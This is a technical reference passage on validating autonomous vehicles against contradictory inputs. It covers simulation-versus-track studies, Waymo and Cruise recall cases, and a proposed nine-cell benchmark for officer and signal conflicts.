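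### Matched tests with small cars

Track testing is slow and labor-intensive. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up, and another half day for around 25 runs. Several later studies instead used model cars, which can fail hundreds of times without injuring anyone.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with its digital twin, a simulated copy. The car followed an 11 m indoor track using one of three lane-keeping networks, while software altered its camera images to mimic blur, noise, weather or poor lighting. Of the 285 altered laps in each setting, the simulated car failed in 197 and the real one in 206. But the real failures were worse, with the car leaving the track for good in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation.

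Simulated and real-world tests can disagree about individual cases even when their totals are nearly equal. The real car failed in 25 (29%) of the 86 conditions in which the simulated car succeeded.

The researchers also added a pattern designed to make the network steer to one side. The simulated car failed in 32 of 36 laps and the real one in 22, so the simulation overstated the failure rate, perhaps because variation in the real images disrupted the pattern. But software added the pattern directly to the images in both settings, so this result doesn't show how closely simulated tests of a printed sign or sticker would match real ones.

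Stocco and colleagues trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real images. That makes all of these comparisons harder to interpret, because some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the two environments.

A later experiment, reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), used the same software to drive a small car around obstacles in four settings. The first was entirely simulated. In the second, known as vehicle-in-the-loop, the real car moved around the room but received simulated sensor data. In the third, mixed reality, the software received real camera images or depth measurements with virtual objects added. The fourth was entirely real.

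They tested a modular system that detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor, and an end-to-end network that used a camera. The table gives the number of runs that failed by hitting an obstacle or leaving the lane.

| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights, either system | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
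| Obstacles near a bend, modular system | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Obstacles near a bend, end-to-end network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular system | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end network | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the 29 runs in each setting, the simulation produced five failures, all of them false alarms, and missed all seven real ones. It also ranked the two systems in the wrong order near the bend, where the end-to-end network drove better in reality. The racing paper calls this reversal a performance flip.

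To find the cause of the missed failures near the bend, the researchers gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the failures came from perception. Using a real car with simulated sensors corrected most of the error in how the car moved, including all of the error in its turning radius on left turns, which was 45% too small in simulation. But this setting still missed half of the perception failures.

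Combining the studies where the counts are clear gives a mixed picture:

| Comparison | Failed in both | False alarms | Missed failures | Passed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Stocco and colleagues, steering attack | 22 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), full simulation | 0 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

No single correction factor would fit all three rows. The simulation was too harsh in one study and missed every real failure in another, and within the 2025 study its errors went in opposite directions for the two driving systems. None of the three experiments set one cue against another, so they don't show how well results from simulated contradictions transfer. They do suggest that results will transfer least well where the outcome depends on perception, such as when a car has to notice an officer's gesture.

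Many studies examine the gap between simulation and reality, but they don't supply this missing evidence. In the 2026 review, 132 of the 235 studies make a direct or matched comparison between the two, but only 61 report measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the simulated images are can't show whether the car would pass or fail the same tests in simulation and in reality.

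### Choosing which simulated results to check

A team that can run only a few physical tests could begin with the simulated passes where the network was least certain. Stocco and colleagues measured uncertainty by running each network several times on the same image, with parts of the network randomly switched off, and comparing the spread of its answers. Repeating only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty on the real car would take 42 physical tests instead of 86 and reveal 21 of the 25 failures that simulation missed. The paper reports that this would miss 5% of failures, but that figure is the four remaining failures divided by all 86 tests, and those four are 16% of the 25 failures.

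Another option is to use two simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) tested three lane-keeping networks in the Udacity and BeamNG simulators and predicted a failure only when both agreed. Together, the two predicted failures better than either did alone. However, the researchers checked the predictions against a third simulation, the digital twin of a small car, so an error shared by all three would go unnoticed.

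Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but can increase missed failures. Suppose each simulator detects 80% of real failures and raises a false alarm in 20% of safe cases, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Real failures detected | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 80% | 20% |
| Both must fail | 64% | 4% |
| Either one fails | 96% | 36% |

Agreement between two simulators is a sensible basis for deciding which bugs to fix first. When choosing what to test on a track, a tester would do better to include cases that fail in either simulator, because a missed failure may later injure somebody. With contradictory inputs, the simulators' errors may not be independent. If each simulator generates both camera and lidar data from a single idealized model of the world, both will miss the same disagreements between sensors.

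### Simulators built from recordings and world models

Newer simulators are designed to narrow the gap between simulation and reality by learning from real sensor data. One approach reconstructs a recorded street as a three-dimensional scene and renders it from new positions, so that a simulated car can brake or change lanes where the recording car did not. NVIDIA offers tools of this kind. The reconstruction is most reliable near the recorded route, because the sensors did not capture areas hidden from it, such as the space behind a parked van.

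Another approach uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop and generates the matching sensor data. Waymo's 2026 world model can generate camera and lidar data, and NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate video. These models can produce scenes that no fleet has recorded. But the 2026 review points out that an image is still synthetic even when a network learned its appearance from real data, so looking realistic isn't evidence that the test result is right.

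Pasios and Nikolaidis worked on a smaller part of the problem, the appearance of simulated images. Their tool uses the CARLA simulator's data on shapes, materials and lighting to make its images resemble real street photographs, at about 13 frames per second. The altered images were closer to real ones by the researchers' measures, and helped to train networks that label each part of a scene. The researchers did not test whether a car drives the same way in the altered images as on a real street.

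Image translation can also add or remove objects in a scene. Pasios and Nikolaidis describe earlier methods that put trees in the sky, and cite a report that the method they build on removed palm trees. If such a tool removes a small temporary sign, the test no longer contains the cue it was designed around. The tool can also create a conflict by accident. CARLA2Real alters only the camera image, so a tree it added would not appear in the lidar data, and a tester might blame the fusion software for an error that the translation introduced.

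The learned style also has limits. Cityscapes, one of the three photograph collections the tool uses, contains only German streets in daylight and good weather. It has no examples of glare, fog or darkness, which are among the most common natural causes of contradictory readings.

It is harder to tell whether a world model can generate consistent sensor data for a contradictory input, such as the van with a picture of a pedestrian on its back. In a conventional simulator, the designer puts the picture on a flat panel, and both the camera image and the lidar data are computed from that panel. The camera image therefore contains a person, while the lidar data contain a flat surface. A world model has to learn this relationship. In most of its training data, a person in the camera image comes with lidar points in the shape of a person, so it may generate lidar points in that shape for the picture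 too, which would remove the contradiction between the two sensors.

A tester can measure this. If the van is 20 m away, all the lidar points from its back should lie close to one plane. Points a metre nearer, in the outline of a person, would reveal the error. The tester could then park a real van with a printed picture at the same distance and compare both sensors' data with the generated versions. Without such a check, generated scenes are more useful for suggesting contradictions than for judging how a car responds to them.

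### Stages of real-world validation

Developers can replace the simulation with real parts one stage at a time. Each stage narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but also limits which tests a crew can run safely.

| Stage | What is real | Contradictions that testers can stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The car's computer or another component | Any, including failed sensors and crashes |
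| Vehicle in the loop | The car and its movement | Any, with no people or solid objects nearby |
| Mixed reality | The car, its sensors and the road | Virtual cones, vehicles or false detections |
| Closed track | Everything, except dummies used in place of people at risk | Altered signs, outdated maps, flaggers and officers at a safe distance |
| Silent running on public roads | Everything, but a human drives | None, only those that occur naturally |
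| Supervised driving | Everything, with a safety driver | None, as above |
| Driverless driving | Everything | None, as above |

The 2026 review notes that names for the early stages, such as "vehicle in the loop", do not specify exactly which components are simulated. A report on a contradictory-input test should therefore list which components were real for each cue. For example, an officer test with a real car and a simulated camera image provides no evidence about whether the real camera would recognise the officer.

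Hardware-in-the-loop tests suit timing faults. An engineer can delay the lidar data by 100 milliseconds, feed both streams to the car's own computer and see whether the system detects the mismatch. The same test on an office workstation could give a different result, because a faster processor might finish with one frame before the next arrives. Even the 2025 study with the small car ran the driving software on a workstation in all four settings, so it couldn't reveal this part of the gap between simulation and reality.

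In Michigan, Feng and colleagues tested a real car among virtual traffic, with one of the tests at the University of Michigan's Mcity track. This method suits tests in which an officer beckons a car through a red light. The signal and the officer can be real, with the officer standing behind a barrier, while the crossing traffic exists only in the simulator. The car therefore can't hit crossing traffic if it enters the junction at the wrong moment.

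Mixed reality also lets a tester directly control how sensors disagree. In the 2025 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the software pasted virtual objects into the camera image. For the depth sensor, it compared the real and virtual distances at each point and kept the nearer one. A tester could add a virtual obstacle only to the camera image, to reproduce an obstacle that the lidar has missed, or only to the depth data, to reproduce one that the camera has missed. But keeping the nearer distance can only add objects, so this method can't hide a real obstacle from the lidar.

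On a closed track, a crew can test a vehicle against the physical cause of a contradiction, such as a worn sign, a low sun or a paddle that a flagger turns around. The time and labor required limit how many tests the crew can run. In the earlier officer example, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 took 3,000 encounters without a failure. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues' crew, eight people would need about 120 days, or 960 person-days, to run that many. Track tests are therefore better for checking whether a simulator's results transfer than for estimating a rare failure rate.

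During silent running, often called shadow mode, a human controls the car while the driving system calculates what it would do. This exposes the system to real officers without endangering them, but it has the limits of any open-loop test.

Supervised driving is a closed-loop test until the safety driver takes over. At 50 km/h, a system with a reaction time of half a second can start responding 31 m from the stop line and still brake firmly to a stop. A safety driver who needs a full second to react has to start responding by about 38 m. A careful driver will therefore sometimes override a car that would have stopped. Simulating what would have happened without the override reintroduces the gap between simulation and reality that the road test was meant to avoid.

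Driverless operation removes this problem but exposes other people to any remaining fault. Passing all the earlier stages does not guarantee that a system will work in service, since at least one robotaxi fix failed there after its developer had validated it.

### What official rules require

European type-approval rules, which set the conditions for selling a vehicle model, require evidence about both the car and the simulator. According to Song and colleagues' summary, manufacturers of automated vehicles must define performance requirements, test against them, document the results, maintain a safety management system and validate any simulation tools they use. A large number of simulated miles therefore isn't enough evidence on its own.

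United Nations guidelines on automated driving combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the developer's safety processes and monitoring of the car in service. They assess a simulation's credibility for a particular purpose. This matters for contradictory inputs because a simulator that predicts braking distances accurately may still be useless for predicting whether a camera recognises a gesture.

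Voluntary standards leave more of the choice to the developer. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating safety through scenarios. UL 4600, a US standard, requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, but doesn't prescribe a particular set of road tests. Another standard, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Song and colleagues describe its aim as testing all relevant scenarios, especially critical ones. An officer overriding a green light is clearly relevant for a car that operates on city streets, but the developer still has to include the case and decide how many variations are enough.

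A simulator used in officer tests could first be validated with matched runs, which repeat the same gestures in simulation and on a track. If the car passed 20 encounters in simulation and then all 20 on the track, the share of simulated passes that fail on the track could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to 1% would take about 300 matched runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to the gestures, lighting and positions that the crew had sampled.

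## What deployed robotaxis have shown

Simulations and track tests can cover only the contradictory inputs that somebody has thought of. Robotaxis in service also encounter others, and recall filings describe some of the resulting failures. A robotaxi operator usually carries out a recall by sending new software to its cars or keeping them off certain roads, rather than by taking them to a garage. It reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. NHTSA publishes the report, but the manufacturer supplies the information, so the stated cause is the company's own diagnosis.

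A recall filing describes a few failures in some detail but usually omits how many times nothing went wrong. Most of the recent cases come from Waymo.

### Stopping for a school bus, then moving off

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. They also shouldn't block a bus that needs to move. These duties rarely conflict, because a bus doesn't need to move while it is letting children off.

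Waymo's software was designed to stop for school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company also describes features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterward, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

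The car had detected the bus and begun to obey the stop arm. A wrong prediction then activated a second rule that conflicted with the first, and the software ranked the second rule higher. The features for priority vehicles existed before the release and had not caused this behaviour, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed the fault.

Waymo's updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This is a better fix than only correcting the wrong prediction, because the car should stay stopped even if a later release repeats the error.

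In the first known event, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. Engineers identified the fault in October, and the fix reached all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last from November 14, and reported no collisions.

NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation after a media report about one incident. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car coming out of a side street, crossing in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and turning left around it. A car stopped across the front of a bus really is in its path, so the same fault may explain this case, though neither document makes the link.

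The Austin school district listed at least five more violations after Waymo had assured it of a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a car that drove on while a student who had crossed in front of it was still in the road, then went through a crosswalk and a junction where all the other vehicles had stopped.

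Some of these violations may have occurred before the last cars received the fix, but that can't explain most of the later ones. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering nearly 3,000 Waymo cars to examine whether a completed recall had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

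The later violations don't prove that the ranking fix failed, because a car can also pass a school bus when it doesn't detect the stop arm or when a person tells it to go. The remedy included other changes to behaviour around school buses, so even a fall in violations wouldn't have shown which change helped. Engineers have to trace each later violation through the software to find out whether the original fault remained.

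### When the remote assistant is wrong

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a human remote assistant a question about a stopped school bus. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The bus's signals contradicted the answer that was supposed to resolve the car's uncertainty. A better ranking of traffic rules would not have prevented this, because the car applied the rules to wrong information.

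How far a car should trust such an answer depends on how certain it already was. Suppose its own software puts the probability that the bus's stop signals are active at 90%, and assistants answer 2% of such questions wrongly. After a "No", the odds fall from 9 to 1 to

9 × 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.18 to 1,

which is a probability of about 16%. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 1%. One "No" would be enough to justify moving only if assistants made fewer than one mistake in about 900 answers.

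If two assistants made mistakes independently, the probability that both would wrongly answer "No" would fall to about 0.4%. An operator could therefore let one person keep a car stopped but require two to agree before it passes a possible school bus. The benefit would be smaller if both people looked at the same unclear image, since they might make the same mistake.

In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, including the criteria the software or a person uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance during an incident. Those records matter because a car's path alone doesn't show whether the software or a person made the mistake.

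Remote assistance can also fail when the answers are right but late. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 switched off many traffic signals. A dark signal creates a mild contradiction, because the map shows a working signal and the camera detects no lit lamp. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a person a confirmation request. That day the requests piled up, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

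Ten remote assistants who each need 30 seconds per question can answer 20 questions a minute. If 1,000 cars each send one question every ten minutes, 100 questions arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 80 a minute. A car could therefore pass a test at a single dark traffic signal, where an assistant answers at once, and still get stuck when the whole district loses power.

Waymo also reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Operators rarely publish counts of encounters, but this one covers only successful crossings, so calculating a failure rate would also require the number of cars that waited too long.

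### Driving into closed freeway lanes

A closed lane often contradicts the map, and the road between the cones may look usable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 events in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. In six of them, on April 11 and 19, 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction.

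Waymo says the cars in the Bay Area events failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These faults need different fixes. Suppose a truck starts to merge and the only free space is beyond a row of cones. A car that moves over because it doesn't recognise the closure needs better perception, while one that recognises it and moves over anyway needs a different ranking of hazards. Waymo doesn't report how many of the seven events belong to each cause.

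The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down helps even if the car is still uncertain, because with firm braking and a half-second reaction time, it needs about 120 m to stop from 65 mph but only about 60 m from 45 mph.

Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance. Freeway service began to resume on June 25, and all cars capable of driverless operation had the new software by June 29.

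In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described construction signs, lights and police in the distance during a ride in May, and recalled that the car sped up. He was frightened and couldn't tell what the software detected, but his account suggests that several warnings of the road closure were visible from inside the car.

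The 13 events took place on only three dates. Unlike human drivers, who make many different mistakes, the cars in a fleet share software, so one confusing closure can cause many of them to make the same mistake. The 13 events may therefore be evidence about only a few road layouts. This clustering also makes it risky to treat a month without such events as proof of a repair, because the cars may not have encountered the layout they handle badly.

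### The events after the remedy

According to the recall documents summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. The company reported no collisions or injuries, and filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, on November 19. It kept its cars off freeways because it had not finished the remedy.

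If those 11 were the only incidents after freeway service restarted on June 25, they all fell in the last 40 of 138 days. If incidents were independent and happened at a constant rate, the chance of that would be (40/138)¹¹, or about one in a million. They probably weren't independent, but even counting the three on November 9 as one, the chance is about one in 70,000. Something had probably changed by October. The cars may have been driving more freeway miles or meeting more roadworks, or a software release may have made them worse. Monthly counts of freeway miles and closures encountered would help distinguish these explanations.

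Waymo attributed the second recall to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. Each layout was probably unusual, but the two recalls together cover 24 events in seven months. Rare circumstances recur when thousands of cars are on the road, and a remedy designed for one set of layouts may not work for others.

### The police traffic break

One of the November incidents involved a traffic break, with no closure sign. California Highway Patrol officers use traffic breaks to slow or hold back freeway traffic. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This creates a gap in which crews can clear debris or a crash further ahead.

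A Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a weaving patrol car. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that route too, according to Rivers. The road beyond the patrol car was open, and each lane became free whenever the patrol car weaved out of it. Overtaking would have been reasonable for a planner that treated the patrol car only as a slow, erratic vehicle. The weaving makes sense only as an instruction, which the officer gives without a gesture or a sign.

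The June remedy had improved how Waymo cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can begin kilometres before the hazard, so the improvement would not have applied if the car found no sign of a construction zone where the break began. Waymo may have had other software for traffic breaks, but the incident shows that any such software was inadequate that day.

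California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the DMV's reasons included the attempt to get around the patrol car and three cars that entered closed construction zones in Burlingame. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country on November 18.

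The company's record of no collisions is compatible with the DMV's description. If a car entering an active work zone had a 2% chance of hitting somebody, eleven entries would still pass without a collision 80% of the time. The clean record therefore can't rule out a serious danger to road workers. It also doesn't show that the risk was as high as 2%, but the DMV did not need to establish a rate before acting.

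### The officer who disappeared from view

The other November recall, 26E087, is the closest to the case that opened this reference. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a short summary of the filing on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, gives the fullest public account of the incident behind it. On May 8, 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer for a moment. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

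The Reuters report in The Straits Times confirms that the car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Neither account gives the colour of the traffic signal, if one was working. The contradiction was therefore between an earlier instruction and a scene that later appeared safe.

The car had recognised the officer's gesture and given it priority, but it stopped obeying once the officer was out of sight. Wang and colleagues found the opposite behaviour in production cars, which keep signs in memory after losing sight of them. A sign hidden behind a truck is still there, but an unseen officer may have walked away or changed the signal, so the software needs a rule for how long an unseen instruction lasts.

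A time limit on the officer's instruction won't work well. A 16 m truck moving at 15 km/h hides a person for nearly four seconds, longer than ordinary tracking software typically keeps a hidden object in memory. A queue of trucks could hide the officer for half a minute. But if the limit is a minute, the car will block the road whenever an officer finishes and leaves. It might be better for the car to follow the instruction until it detects a new signal, sees the officer leave, or has other good evidence that manual control has ended.

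The collision also shows why the law gives officers' instructions such high priority. An obstruction hid the approaching vehicle from the car, but the officer may have been able to see it. A junction that looks clear to a waiting car is weak evidence against an instruction from someone with a better view.

Waymo rolled out an update between mid-September and November 6. The available accounts don't explain how the new software stores an instruction, and they describe only a case in which the right action was to stay stopped. It is therefore unclear whether the update would also cover an officer who beckons a car through a red light.

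### Correct at first, wrong a few seconds later

In the school-bus and officer cases, the car made the right decision and then abandoned it. A floodwater recall involved a similar failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo filed the recall after a car entered a flooded road in San Antonio.

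A tester who shows the system one image and asks for the next action could miss all of these faults. The system would have correctly answered "stop" if asked about the officer before the truck passed. An open-loop replay might also miss that fault if the recording ended as soon as the car had stopped. To find it, a tester would have had to continue the scene and hide the officer.

In each case, the car had a safe option, unlike in many of the crashes that simulated searches find. It could have stayed behind the stop line, waited for the bus or stopped before the water.

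### Similar faults at Cruise

Three incidents at Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, suggest that these faults aren't unique to Waymo's software. In March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said the car had detected both sections of the bus and then lost sight of the front one. It kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section, although its sensors could detect the rear section slowing down. Cruise recalled the software on 300 cars.

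Lengthening a car's memory isn't a general solution, because the Cruise car gave too much weight to something it could no longer see, while the Waymo car at the officer's junction gave too little. The Cruise car should have used its current measurement of the bus's rear section instead of its older prediction. An empty-looking junction shouldn't have overridden the officer's earlier instruction, because it didn't show whether the officer had withdrawn it.

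In August 2023, a Cruise car entered a San Francisco junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The engine's siren and flashing lights took priority over the green light. Cruise reported that the car had identified the engine but had trouble predicting its path, because the engine was using the oncoming lane to get past traffic at a red light. The software had predicted that the engine would stay in its usual lane.

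The most serious case came that October, after another driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began a manoeuvre to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). This resembles the school-bus fault, in that a misreading of the scene made the car move when it should have stayed still.

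Cruise later admitted that a crash report it had sent to NHTSA left out the dragging. Omissions like this weaken any comparison of companies by their number of published incidents. Waymo's list is long partly because its fleet is large and its filings are detailed. A company with a short list may have safer cars, drive fewer miles or file less complete reports.

### How long the repairs took

The dates in Waymo's three completed repairs allow a rough comparison:

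| Fault | First known event | Fix in all cars | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off at a school bus | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 56 days | More violations and a federal query |
| Entering freeway construction zones | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 79 days | 11 more incidents from October 1 |
| Moving after losing sight of an officer | May 8, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | 182 days | Too early to tell |

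Waymo could reduce the danger from freeway closures before it had a software fix, because an operator can exclude a type of road from the operational design domain. It restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events in April, again in May and a third time in November. An officer may start directing traffic at any city junction, so Waymo had no comparable set of roads to exclude. The fleet kept driving in cities during the 182 days, including the months before the first cars received the update.

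More failures of the same general kind followed two of the three repairs. The first freeway remedy had passed whatever checks Waymo used before it reopened the service, and Waymo had described the school-bus fix as successfully validated. The later failures may have had different causes, but school districts and road crews care about whether the cars still pass stopped school buses or enter closed lanes.

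### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These failures occurred in Waymo's fleet, whose reported injury-crash rate through June 2026 was 82% below the company's human-driver benchmark. Rivers notes that Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo's own researchers compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. They count the company's crashes from reports it must submit to NHTSA, and estimate the human rate from police crash records and mileage in the areas where its cars operate. Police records miss many minor crashes, so the researchers adjust for unreported ones. Kristofer Kusano's team at Waymo published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark.

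The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so the reduction would be smaller against a sober driver in a new car. But outsiders can check Waymo's crash count against NHTSA's public data, and the difference is too large to be explained by a small error in the benchmark.

Another study, by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. It found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Claims don't depend on whether the police attended, which was a weakness of the other method. But because Waymo employees took part, this study wasn't fully independent either.

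Averages like these are weak evidence about contradictory inputs, for the reasons given in the section on road miles. The 12 school-bus citations, 24 freeway events and the officer case total 37 events, and the published accounts mention a collision in only one. Freeway workers and schoolchildren also face risks that an average over all city driving can hide.

A robotaxi fleet can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly fail to follow traffic rules. Robotaxis don't get drunk or look at phones, which should prevent many common crashes, but this doesn't help them interpret a weaving patrol car.

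### Why the number of encounters matters

One well-documented failure can refute a claim that a system always obeys an officer. If the company has traced the fault, a report of the failure can also show how it happened, as the school-bus filing does. It can't show how often the system fails, because twelve citations could come from a car that nearly always stops correctly or from one that often doesn't.

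NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a count needed to calculate the citation rate. If each of the 3,067 affected cars met one stopped bus a week during the eight weeks from the first known event to the end of the update, there would have been about 24,500 encounters, or one citation for every 2,000. If each car met one every four weeks, the rate would be one in 500.

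The true violation rate would be higher, since police and school-bus cameras don't catch every violation. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing doesn't give that rate. Without comparable counts for the cars and human drivers, nobody can tell which illegally passed school buses more often.

A count of encounters would also make it easier to check a repair. If the old failure rate was one in 2,000, showing that the rate had fallen would take about 6,000 encounters without a failure, under the bound used earlier for road miles. At one encounter per car per week, the fleet would have had that many in two weeks.

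Case reports also capture some kinds of failure more often than others. All the Waymo recalls described here concern cars that moved when they should have stopped or stayed out. A car that fails to follow an officer's order to proceed through a red light may hold up traffic for several minutes without causing damage, and may never appear in a recall. The San Francisco power cut attracted attention because many cars stopped at once. A single car stuck in front of an officer would probably appear only in the operator's logs, so the absence of such cases from the recalls is poor evidence that robotaxis handle them well.

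## How to design a benchmark for contradictory inputs

Recall filings rarely mention a car that waits too long in front of an officer, so a benchmark has to test that case deliberately. It also has to show why a car failed. DriveCombo and TrafficSignBench each cover only part of the problem.

The nine-cell design, the memory test and the scoring scheme below are this reference's own proposals. Nobody has tested them as a whole, though published work supports several of their parts. The results in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

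### Nine versions of one junction

In the running example, a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h. An officer and a traffic signal may each tell it to go or stop, and either may be absent. That gives nine versions of the scene, or cells, each with its own correct action:

| | No signal | Green signal | Red signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No officer | Go if the way is clear | Go | Stop |
| Officer beckons | Go | Go | **Go** |
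| Officer raises an arm | Stop | **Stop** | Stop |

One cell has no cue, four have one, two have cues that agree, and the two in bold have cues that conflict. "No signal" means the junction has no signal heads, because a dark signal is itself a cue. In the "no officer" cells, a person in ordinary clothes stands in the officer's place with both arms down. Otherwise, a car that reacts to anybody near the road might seem to recognise officers.

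The road, weather, other traffic and starting speed stay the same in all nine cells. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) matched 100 pairs of simulated routes in this way. One route in each pair was a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changed one feature, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The success rates of seven learned driving systems fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. Because the location and traffic were the same, the fall could be attributed to the change.

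Matching also makes it harder to score well without looking at the scene. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from short pieces of recorded driving, the planner scored 91.1 without seeing the current traffic, compared with 93.7 for the camera-based original. It drove more cautiously than the original. In most of the examined cases where it stopped at a red light or crosswalk, the car was already braking when the test began. The same substitution caused a much larger drop on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes and a less informative starting state.

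In the nine-cell design, a car that ignores both cues does the same thing every time, so it can be right in at most five cells and in only one of the two conflicts. A tester should confirm this by running the benchmark once with the cameras off. A higher score would mean that something in the starting state or the map reveals the correct action.

### Separating a missed officer from a wrong choice

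The conflict penalty compares how often the car obeys the officer with and without a contradictory signal:

conflict penalty = success with the officer alone − success with the officer against the signal.

If a car succeeds in 95% of runs with the officer alone and 60% when the signal contradicts the officer, its penalty is 35 percentage points. It can usually recognise and obey an officer, so most of its failures in the second test come from adding the signal. If it succeeds in 62% of runs with the officer alone and 60% with the contradictory signal, the penalty is 2 points, and the engineers should work on recognition first.

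The penalty needs the underlying success rates beside it, and the two directions need separate results. Four extreme cars illustrate why:

| Car | Raised arm, no signal | Raised arm, green | Beckoning, no signal | Beckoning, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Doesn't recognise officers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Recognises officers but ranks the signal higher | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
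| Obeys officers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The car that always stops has a conflict penalty of zero in both directions, like the car that obeys officers. The car that doesn't recognise officers passes the beckoning test without a signal because it would have driven through the clear junction anyway, but its failure in the raised-arm test shows that it missed the officer.

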